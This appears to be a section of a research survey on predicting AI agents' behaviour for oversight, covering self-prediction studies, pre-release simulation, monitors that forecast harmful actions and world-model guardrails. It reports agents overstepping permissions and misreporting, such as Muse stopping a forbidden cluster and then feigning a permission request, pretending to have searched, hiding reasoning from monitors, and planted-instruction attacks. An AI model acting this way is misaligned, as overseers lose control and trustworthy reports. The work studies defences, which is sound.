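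An agent's surroundings may also contain people and other agents who make their own decisions. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how this affects prediction using records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A model trained on past games predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it was given everyone's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it was given only one player's. Larger models and longer histories barely narrowed the gap.

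The same forecasts score much higher on a more lenient measure that gives credit for each army or fleet predicted correctly. The model that knew one player's orders got 84.3 out of 100, but predicting that nothing would move got 81.5, because most pieces stay where they are. A predictor of an AI agent could get a similarly misleading high score by getting all the routine actions right.

### Asking a model what it would do

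The simplest way to predict an agent's behaviour is to ask the agent. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking a company's policy. Each evaluation covered many situations. In the test of giving in to pressure, for example, each situation was an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then correlated various predictions with the measured rates across situations. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the prediction contained no information about which situations were worse.

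| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, shown those questions | 0.35 |
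| The model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' predictions evidently reflect some information about how AI systems behave, but little about how those systems differ from one another. Asking a model about itself also introduced a bias. Its estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower than when the same question was about AI agents in general.

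The predictor with the best average in the table used only other models' behaviour. It predicted a model's rate of cheating on tests very well, with a correlation of 0.89, but failed to predict policy violations by customer-service agents, where the correlation was −0.09. Models differed most from one another on the customer-service evaluation. Their own predictions were hardly better there, with a correlation of 0.11 even when they saw how each task began. Blandfort and Pawar note that this may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction from its opening.

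Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improves its self-predictions, but only for the kind of behaviour in the record. The training also changes the model's behaviour, so its self-predictions partly describe how it behaved before. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no sign that such training draws on private knowledge. The researchers trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

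Earlier work found that models trained this way predict themselves better than other models can. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that advantage but describes a dispute about its cause. A model may just be good at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. Whatever the cause, a close relative of the agent may predict it about as well as the agent itself, which an overseer could use.

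Models are more informative when they explain a decision they have just made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two details. Seeing the explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best explainers it corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations written by other models for the same answers helped less.

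But about 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would choose to continue straight again.

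These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar because the tasks differ. An explanation of one decision helps predict the next one if the two cases are nearly the same, but a general statement such as "I would not do that" is poor evidence of what an agent will do in a situation it has not yet faced.

### Rehearsing a release

Developers can also predict a model's behaviour by running it in a simulated deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counts how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model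 to check the forecast.

The method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84% of cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the categories of forbidden content that OpenAI's older tests also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

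Assuming that the previous model's rate would stay the same was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a better estimate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The Sokoban experiment had the same weakness, since even an accurate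 copy of the agent is of limited use when the simulated environment differs from the real one.

Agents are harder to predict because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. OpenAI's researchers used a language model to simulate a coding agent's tools. When the simulator had only basic information, another model mistook the simulated runs for real ones 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, which is close to chance.

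Companies that deploy agents use simpler versions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for customer-service agents that runs 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. The simulator invents the response of any tool that would change something, so it cannot show what the agent's actions would do to the company's real systems.

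Any simulation of this kind can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. A failure rate can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't identify which conversation will go wrong. An overseer watching one agent needs a forecast for that agent's run.

### Predicting a more capable agent

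A predictor that has to run before an agent acts will often be smaller and faster than the agent, and therefore less capable. *Vingean uncertainty* presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about what such a model can predict. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he could not write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself.

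The argument's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as it did by making those moves. People who play worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all its moves, but they can still predict that it will beat them.

A person can be sure of the result of a chess game without being sure of the moves that lead to it. Suppose an ordinary player writes down a probability for each move the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move by Deep Blue probably means that it found something the player missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue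 is probably a blunder.

Yampolskiy (2019) presents a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. A weaker predictor can still get many actions right without meeting that standard, because some are forced and others are obvious. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, everyone can know the best move. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an agent that is less capable overall can also be unpredictable if it considers options that people tend to overlook.

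The argument does not rule out predicting an agent's behaviour by running a copy of it, since the copy is just as capable. But the copy gives warning only if it runs faster than the original. In Blahunka's overnight log, the model was working for only 26% of the time, so a copy whose simulated tools returned results instantly might have finished in about a quarter of the time. However, the copy would also have acted on any errors in those simulated results.

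A predictor weaker than the agent will err most often when the agent finds an approach that the predictor missed, and those are the actions an overseer most needs to know about.

Predicting outcomes instead of actions avoids some of this difficulty, but only if the overseer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, as Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. Bellot and colleagues show that if an agent may be pursuing a goal with no known relationship to the one people observe, its past behaviour does not rule out any behaviour in a new setting. Even an overseer who knows the goal may not know how the agent will achieve it. For example, they may correctly predict that a capable coding agent will make all the tests pass without knowing whether it will fix the bug or rewrite the tests.

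## Forecasting a harmful action before it happens

An overseer who can only allow or stop an agent's actions needs to know whether a harmful one is coming. A forecaster receives only the steps before the harmful act, and each may look acceptable. Suppose an agent running PhD admissions publishes the selection criteria, adjusts the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses which applicants would suit which supervisors. An honest administrator would do the same, but so would someone preparing to reserve places for candidates tied to particular staff.

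Warning signs of a harmful action may appear in the agent's record of actions, in statistics on how similar runs ended, or in the agent's internal states. Forecasters use these signs to predict what the agent will do, whereas world-model guardrails simulate the effects of a proposed action.

### Reading the record of actions

The admissions example comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 action sequences from academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The researchers had GPT-5-mini invent situations, tasks and hidden objectives. For each task, the model then wrote an honest sequence of 5 to 10 steps and an unethical one that served the hidden objective. Each early step of the unethical sequence had to look innocent on its own. In first drafts, phrases such as "presented as" revealed the deception, so the researchers replaced them with neutral wording. They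 then cut each unethical sequence just before its first openly unethical step and asked people and models how it would end.

The benchmark scores forecasters by F1, which combines recall, the share of truly harmful cases that a forecaster flags, with precision, the share of its alarms that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Forecaster | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
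| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 0.796 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 |
| Answering "harmful" every time | 0.667 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.222 |

GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but it had written the sequences.

Half of the sequences are harmful, so a forecaster that always answers "harmful" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, averaged exactly 0.667 and had probably learned nothing more useful than always giving that answer. Gemma3-27B scored about halfway between this baseline and a perfect F1 of 1.

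The probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B as it reads a sequence. Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A score as low as 0.222 on balanced data means it caught at most about a quarter of the harmful sequences. Its training covered openly harmful text, which these sequences don't contain. The other models also did worse when the individual steps looked more innocent.

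All four Qwen3 models tested with and without reasoning had lower average scores when they reasoned before answering. The score of the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fell from 0.796 to 0.588. In many of the missed cases, the model either took a formal procedure as a sign of good faith or judged each step separately without considering their combined effect.

Qwen3-8B scored lower with reasoning partly because it raised fewer alarms. It missed 45% of the harmful sequences, up from 32% without reasoning, but its alarms were much more reliable. If 8% of sequences were harmful, 83% of its alarms would be right with reasoning, compared with 45% without. The larger model missed 52% with reasoning, up from 27%, and its precision stayed about the same.

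People's lead over the models is less certain than the table suggests. People judged 200 of the 1,000 sequences, and the researchers dropped anyone whose F1 was below 0.3. On complete sequences, which show the unethical act, people averaged only 0.83. Seeing the act is unlikely to have made the task harder, so their higher score of 0.907 without seeing it is probably partly due to dropping the weakest judges, unless the researchers calculated the two scores differently.

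The synthetic data is a bigger limitation. One model wrote every sequence, and the harmful ones follow a plan from the first step. A real agent may have no such plan until it meets an obstacle halfway through a job. Its log may also contain hundreds of routine tool calls instead of ten sentences. The researchers reworded only the unethical versions, so some difference in style may remain that a trained probe could pick up.

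*HINTBench* (2026) cuts each unsafe AI agent run just after its first risky action, which makes the task easier because the run already contains evidence of risk. Even so, the best model scored 64 out of 100, compared with 80 on complete runs, and guard models scored near chance.

### Counting how earlier runs continued

Someone who knows exactly which outcome to avoid can estimate its probability from the agent's earlier runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, first released as Pro2Guard, that does this. The paper's example is a household robot that must not leave a hot stove unattended for more than 10 minutes.

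An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. In the stove example, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for 10 minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. The software converts recorded runs into sequences of states and counts how often each state follows another. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability that the stove will be on next is 17%. The software also adds one imaginary observation to the count for every physically possible transition, so that a gap in the records does not make an event look impossible.

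The result is a Markov chain, in which the chance r of eventually reaching the unsafe state follows from the chances one step later:

r(state) = sum over next states of (chance of moving there) × r(next state)

By definition, r is 1 for the unsafe state and 0 for a run that has finished safely.

Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely 80% of the time and walks out 20% of the time. Once out, it returns 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. Then

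r(in) = 0.2 × r(out)

r(out) = 0.3 + 0.7 × r(in)

Solving the two equations gives a 7% chance of becoming unsafe for a robot in the kitchen and a 35% chance for one that has left. The chances of staying safe are therefore 93% and 65%.

ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe drops below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9 or 0.7, it would intervene as soon as this robot left the kitchen, but at 0.5 it would not intervene in time. The software can solve the equations in advance and look up the answer during the run, which took less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

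Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor raised an alarm, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent reconsider.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
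| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

When the monitor stopped runs at a threshold of 0.5, it removed 47% of the unsafe runs and 31% of the completed tasks. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so the monitor's forecasts were informative but not very selective. Warning the agent instead worked much better. It removed 65% of the unsafe runs and 20% of the completed tasks, and an agent can continue its task after a false alarm.

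The second test used a driving simulator whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Wang and colleagues ran the monitor on seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and measured how long before the event it raised an alarm. They also ran it on safe drives.

| Threshold | Average warning (seconds) | Shortest | Longest | False alarms on safe drives |
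|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 0.01 | 15.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 18.4 | 0.77 | 38.7 | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so it is not evidence that the monitor could predict the event. The 7-second average at the lowest threshold is the useful result, but the warnings varied widely, and two of the seven came less than half a second before the event. The shortest was too short to be useful because a single check took about a tenth of a second.

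A theorem bounds the error in the method's estimated probabilities if there are enough recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but they used 30. The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that affects the future. A robot that has already forgotten the stove twice today may be more likely to forget it again, but the model treats it as being in the same state as a robot that never has.

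For an AI agent with a general-purpose computer, the hardest part is the first, defining the unsafe state before anything goes wrong. An expert can do this for a stove or a red light, and for a short list of known dangers such as deleting a production database, but nobody could list every way a coding agent might exceed its authority.

### Reading the agent's internal states

A model's internal states can contain information about harm that its answers do not reveal. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, compared pairs of agent runs with identical messages and final actions. Only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, which made one call in each pair unsafe. The verdicts of three guard models were no better than chance at ranking the unsafe run as riskier. A simple calculation on the same models' internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

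In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) extended the idea from completed runs to actions that had not happened yet. They built 24 kinds of task, each in two versions that differ in a single fact. In one task, an agent has to cut a cloud-computing bill and finds a cluster of machines that would save enough money if it were switched off. The cluster's record says in one version that stopping it is allowed, and in the other that it is not. Because only that fact differs, a forecaster cannot succeed by learning that stopping clusters is suspicious.

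Four openly available models acted as agents with simulated tools. After reading the decisive fact, Gemma-4 took the forbidden action in 13% of runs, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%. In one run, Muse read that it was not allowed to stop the cluster and stopped it anyway. It then asked for permission as though it had not yet acted. When the owner refused, Muse told the user that the refusal had prevented the saving.

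The forecaster is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the agent's network, with weights fitted on earlier runs. Fayyazi and colleagues report its accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect forecaster gets 1. They compared the forecaster with a classifier trained on the text of the runs and with a language model given the history and the agent's written reasoning.

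| Moment | Violations compared with | Internal states | Text classifier | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the fact appears | Runs without a violation | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before | Other actions | 0.660 | 0.714 | – |
| One action before | Other actions | 0.756 | 0.778 | – |
| Just before the action | Other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the action | The same action, authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
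| Just before the action | Both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

"Just before the action" means after the agent has finished reasoning about its next step and before it writes the command. By then the agent has written down its plan, and reading the plan works as well as reading the network's internal states. Fayyazi and colleagues preregistered a test of whether internal states would beat both text methods at this moment, and found that they did not. Their lead over the text classifier was too small to count, and the language-model monitor did slightly better than they did. Internal states did have a statistically reliable lead just after the fact appeared, when the agent had written nothing about it, but their AUROC was 0.58, which is not much better than guessing.

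Fayyazi and colleagues told some agents that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions, which gave those agents a reason to hide it. The language-model monitor still flagged 96% of their violating turns, compared with 85% for the forecaster that uses internal states. Internal states were better than that monitor for forecasting whether such an agent would later lie about what it had done.

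The clear advantage of using internal states is speed. The network has already computed the numbers, so the weighted sum takes only 9 to 19 millionths of a second. The test system needed an extra pass through the network, which brought the time for a check to up to a tenth of a second. The language-model monitor took 33 seconds, longer than the agents' own turns. An overseer could run the internal-state check on every action and use the language-model monitor only for suspicious ones.

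The forecaster appears to detect the agent's belief that it lacks permission, so it may miss harm that an agent does by honest mistake. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, it flagged less than 10% of the actions that the planted instructions caused. The instructions included the user's name, and the agents took them as genuine. After the researchers refitted the forecaster on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it caught almost 90%.

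Accuracy also drops on unfamiliar kinds of violation. When Fayyazi and colleagues left one of the eight task families out of the training data, the AUROC on that family averaged 0.81 instead of 0.90, a bigger drop than they had set as acceptable. Jiao and Anderson's best readout averaged 86 out of 100 on benchmarks it was trained on and 66 on others, compared with 61 for the strongest guard model.

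### Acting on the forecast

Fayyazi and colleagues used the forecaster as a gate that each proposed action must pass before the agent carries it out. They set the threshold so that about 10% of authorised critical actions would trigger a false alarm. At that setting, the gate flagged between 84% and 98% of violations, depending on the model.

When the gate flagged an action, the system made the agent rewrite that turn while nudging its internal states in a direction associated with avoiding violations. Nudging every turn also reduced violations, but it disrupted legitimate work. The share of turns in which Qwen3.8 made progress on authorised tasks fell from 84% to 35%. The share was 80% when the system nudged only the flagged turns.

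The researchers restarted runs from just before a violation, so the violation rates below are much higher than in ordinary runs. On Gemma-4, using the gate once at the critical moment cut violations on that turn from 41% to 5.5%. But the agent still had the same goal and faced the same obstacle, and when the researchers let the runs continue for six more turns, 70% of the prevented violations happened after all.

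Checking every action worked better. It reduced violations over the whole run from 68% to 15% on Gemma-4, although repeated false alarms lowered completion of authorised tasks from 100% to 94%. In the final design, the first alarm in a run triggers a nudge, and each later alarm sends the proposed action to an approver.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% |
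| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% |
| Muse | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% |

The approver in these tests applied each scenario's permission rule, so it knew the right answer, which a busy person may not. The researchers also tried a language model as the approver on the recorded requests. It kept nearly all of the benefit if it could pass unclear cases to a person, which it did for a quarter of the requests.

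The weak result for gpt-oss probably has little to do with forecasting. The gate caught most violations on every model, but after the first alarm the system carries out the rewritten action without checking it again, so the violation goes through if the nudge fails. A similar gate based on the language-model monitor prevented about as many violations as the internal one on the turn where they would have happened. Much of the benefit therefore comes from checking each action rather than from any particular way of reading the agent.

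### Earlier warnings are less reliable

All three kinds of forecaster lose accuracy as they predict further ahead. With only the first 40% of the harmless steps, Gemma3-27B's average F1 on PreAct-Bench falls from 0.84 to 0.26, and the probe's falls from 0.77 to 0.04. ProbGuard's average warning time increases from 7 to 18 seconds only if every safe drive triggers an alarm. The internal-state forecaster scores 0.94 just before the action and 0.58 when the decisive fact appears. *JANUS* (2026) reports the same pattern for a guard that steps in during a run. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time when the guard could use only the first quarter of the run, and 7% when it could use all of it.

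GPT-4o is an odd exception in PreAct-Bench, scoring 0.79 with 40% of the steps but 0.61 with all of them. The researchers do not explain why.

These figures use different measures, so they cannot be compared to find the best method at a given distance. They do show two ways to get an earlier warning, both of which reduce accuracy. A forecaster can judge from less evidence, or it can raise the alarm at a lower level of suspicion, as ProbGuard does when its threshold is set higher.

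Part of the loss is unavoidable. Before the decisive fact appears, the two versions of each task in the Fayyazi experiment are identical, so no forecaster can tell them apart. The measured AUROC at that stage was between 0.48 and 0.51. In about a fifth of the violating runs, the violation was the first consequential action after the fact appeared, so the longest possible warning was less than one action.

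No forecaster here has shown useful accuracy close to 30 actions ahead, which is the warning a reviewer with a 2-minute delay needed in the earlier example. The accurate forecasts come just before the action, when only software can respond in time unless the agent waits for a person to decide.

### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate forecaster raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 3% of an agent's runs head towards a violation, as 3% of Muse's did, and a forecaster catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 27 of the 30 heading for a violation and 97 of the 970 harmless ones, so about 22% of its 124 alarms would be true.

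In general, if p is the share of harmful runs, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are true = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The table keeps recall at 90%.

| Harmful runs | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 3% | 22% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Raising recall hardly improves the share of alarms that are correct. If 3% of runs are harmful and 10% of harmless runs trigger a false alarm, only 24% of alarms would be correct even if the forecaster caught every violation. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise that share to 74%.

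A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases can overstate how precise a model's alarms would be when harm is rare. PreAct-Bench therefore recalculates precision for a setting in which 8% of cases are harmful, a rate based on the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but only 35% of its alarms would be right in that setting. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the harmful sequences. None of the seven models compared both caught at least 75% of the harmful cases and was right in at least 70% of its alarms.

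False alarms also add up if the forecaster checks every action instead of giving one verdict per run. With a 10% false-alarm rate on each action and independent errors, 96% of harmless 30-action runs would trigger at least one false alarm. The false-alarm rate is usually lower on routine actions than on the difficult cases researchers use to set a threshold. On AgentDojo, the refitted gate flagged 2.8% of Gemma-4's actions, including true alarms. At that rate, more than half of 30-action runs would still contain an alarm.

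## Using forecasts to block or revise an agent's actions

Software can read the exact action an agent has proposed just before the agent acts, so only the action's effects need to be predicted. A guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run, can forecast these effects with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow a given action. NASA's engineers did something similar when they simulated Claude's finished plan for the Perseverance rover. An agent that chooses one step at a time needs a new forecast at every step.

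### From proposal to decision

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to run a software project that needs a different version of Python. The agent proposes to change the version that the whole computer uses. This would solve the immediate problem but break the computer's package manager and other services, and repairing them could mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only whether the command looks dangerous would probably allow it.

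A world-model guardrail handles the proposal in these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action but does not run it.
2. The world model receives the proposal, the current state of the computer, the recent history and a list of safety rules. It forecasts what the action would change and which rules it would break.
3. The guardrail turns the forecast into a risk score or a verdict.
4. In an advisory design, the forecast goes back to the agent, which may change the action or go ahead anyway. In a gated design, the guardrail decides whether the action runs.
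5. If the gate blocks the action, the agent usually learns why and proposes another. The new proposal goes through the same check, until one passes or the allowed attempts run out.

The world model only has to predict consequences if the forecast stops at the proposed action. A longer forecast also has to predict the agent's later choices, because they affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues consider long step-by-step simulations unreliable. Their world model describes the immediate change on the screen and then assesses the lasting effect in general terms, such as whether the action creates a permanent obstacle.

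### Five designs

SafePred's world model is an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. When an action's risk score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a warning and revises its plan for the whole task.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a phone by tapping its screen. The guard first rejects plainly harmful instructions, then describes in words the screen each proposed tap would produce. A description takes less computation to generate than an image and contains what matters for safety, such as whether the tap would confirm a payment. The guard ends the task at the first action it judges unsafe and does not give the agent another try.

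Vanguard, the guard in *JANUS*, writes a summary of how the run will probably continue, then uses it to judge the run. Training rewarded summaries both for matching what happened and for leading to the right verdict.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places a guard on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The guard forecasts the state that each tool call will lead to, then removes any tool that could cause serious harm from that state before the agent makes its next choice. For example, an agent with administrator rights might switch off a firewall that is blocking its work. If the guard has removed the tool for doing that, the agent may open a single port instead. The guard also blocks any call whose forecast result is already unsafe. In one case, the guard missed an ambiguous result in a search for a guest and left the email tool available. This second check then stopped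 the agent from sending sensitive access records to the wrong person.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts that consist only of numbers. A small network keeps a fixed-length summary of the run, updates it with each proposed action and predicts the next state. It then uses that prediction to compute one score for immediate harm and another for risk that builds up over several steps. A high immediate score blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold.

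All five teams report large improvements:

| System | Measure | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Computer tasks without a policy violation (OS-Harm) | 87% | 99% |
| SafePred | The same for web tasks with planted instructions (WASP) | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| SafeMCP | Safety rate of GPT-4o with simulated tools (ToolEmu) | 42% | 99% |
| JANUS | Successful attacks, average of four benchmarks | 39.7% | 7.1% |
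| SeerGuard | Risk-cost score of Qwen3-VL (lower is better) | 0.347 | 0.135 |
| DreamGuard | Unsafe runs interrupted before the first harmful action (SafetyDrift) | – | 96.3% |

The guards' effect on useful work varied. SafePred raised its agent's task completion rate from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63% to 98% on WASP. One of its rules requires every action to serve the user's goal, so SafePred also corrects an agent that repeats a useless step or follows a planted instruction. JANUS did not change performance on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. SafeMCP lowered the rate of useful completion on ToolEmu from 25% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 54% to 42% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

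SeerGuard's effect on low-risk tasks is harder to see because Yu and colleagues report composite scores. The risk-cost score in the table is 0.8 times the share of high-risk tasks completed plus 0.2 times the share of low-risk tasks refused. The underlying rates can be calculated because the scores are published under several weightings. With the guard, GPT-5.1 completed about 13% of high-risk tasks instead of 37%, but it also completed only about 65% of low-risk tasks instead of 92%.

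Delayed harm is the main argument for forecasting, but SafePred's tests contain little of it. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having delayed risks. Without a guard, the agent broke the rules in only three of them, and SafePred prevented all three violations. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also prevented all three, but with that instruction the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks.

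DreamGuard's best result also comes from a small test, taken from the same benchmark as its training data. The reported percentages are consistent with 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On average, DreamGuard stepped in 3.6 actions before the first harmful one, and it raised a false alarm on one safe run. It did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, stepping in early on 35% of the unsafe runs in ASSE-Security and raising false alarms on 29% of the safe runs in AgentDojo. SafeMCP also did worse on tools it had not trained with, but it still raised GPT-4o's safety score from 31% to 78%.

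Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, and it flagged only 37% of the unsafe runs in SafetyDrift and 15% of those in ASSE-Security. These were recorded runs, in which an agent cannot respond to advice, and the tasks differed from those in SafePred's own tests. Both sets of results can therefore be right, but the gap suggests that SafePred's success depends on more than recognising danger.

### Advice compared with a gate

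In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much influence the forecasts had to find out which part of a guardrail produces the benefit. Four models acted as agents, and each normally served as its own world model, forecasting as SafePred does. The agents worked with no forecasts, with forecasts they could request as advice, or with a gate that checked their actions and sent blocked ones back for revision.

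One test environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with limits on the tools, records and information an agent may use. The table gives scores out of 100 for respecting those limits (safety) and for finishing the work (completion).

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
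| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer, though GLM and GPT also finished less of their work. Advice made two agents safer and the other two, including Qwen, less safe. Qwen's safety also fell with advice when another model made the forecasts, by 5.9 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 4.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gate still made Qwen safer with those predictors, but only by about 3 to 4 points.

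The gate was less useful in the other environment, IS-Bench, which consists of simulated household tasks. The share of runs that passed both the task and the safety checks rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell by 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points for the other three agents.

Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its share of safe and successful runs was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. The forecasts themselves cannot have caused the drop, so either chance or the offer of advice can shift a score by several points.

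When agents consulted the world model, they often changed their proposed action without making it safer. In HarnessAudit, agents requested advice in 25 to 47% of runs. After receiving advice, their next proposal differed from the original in 88 to 95% of cases, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0 to 20%.

Agents also sometimes treated a low-risk forecast as permission. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The world model found no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

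Agents can fail to benefit from even perfect forecasts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave agents an exact copy of their environment, where the agents could test an action before taking it. The tasks included the box puzzle Sokoban, navigation and handling objects with a robot arm. Most models outside the GPT-5 family had a lower average success rate when the copy was available.

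The same study included questions about images, for which a video generator made the predictions. Across the experiments, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predicted outcomes. Larger GPT models called the simulator less often than smaller ones. Llama models called it most but benefited little, and forcing agents to simulate did not reliably help. Qian and colleagues trace the failures to poor choices about what to simulate, misreadings of the results, and unstable decisions about how to act on them.

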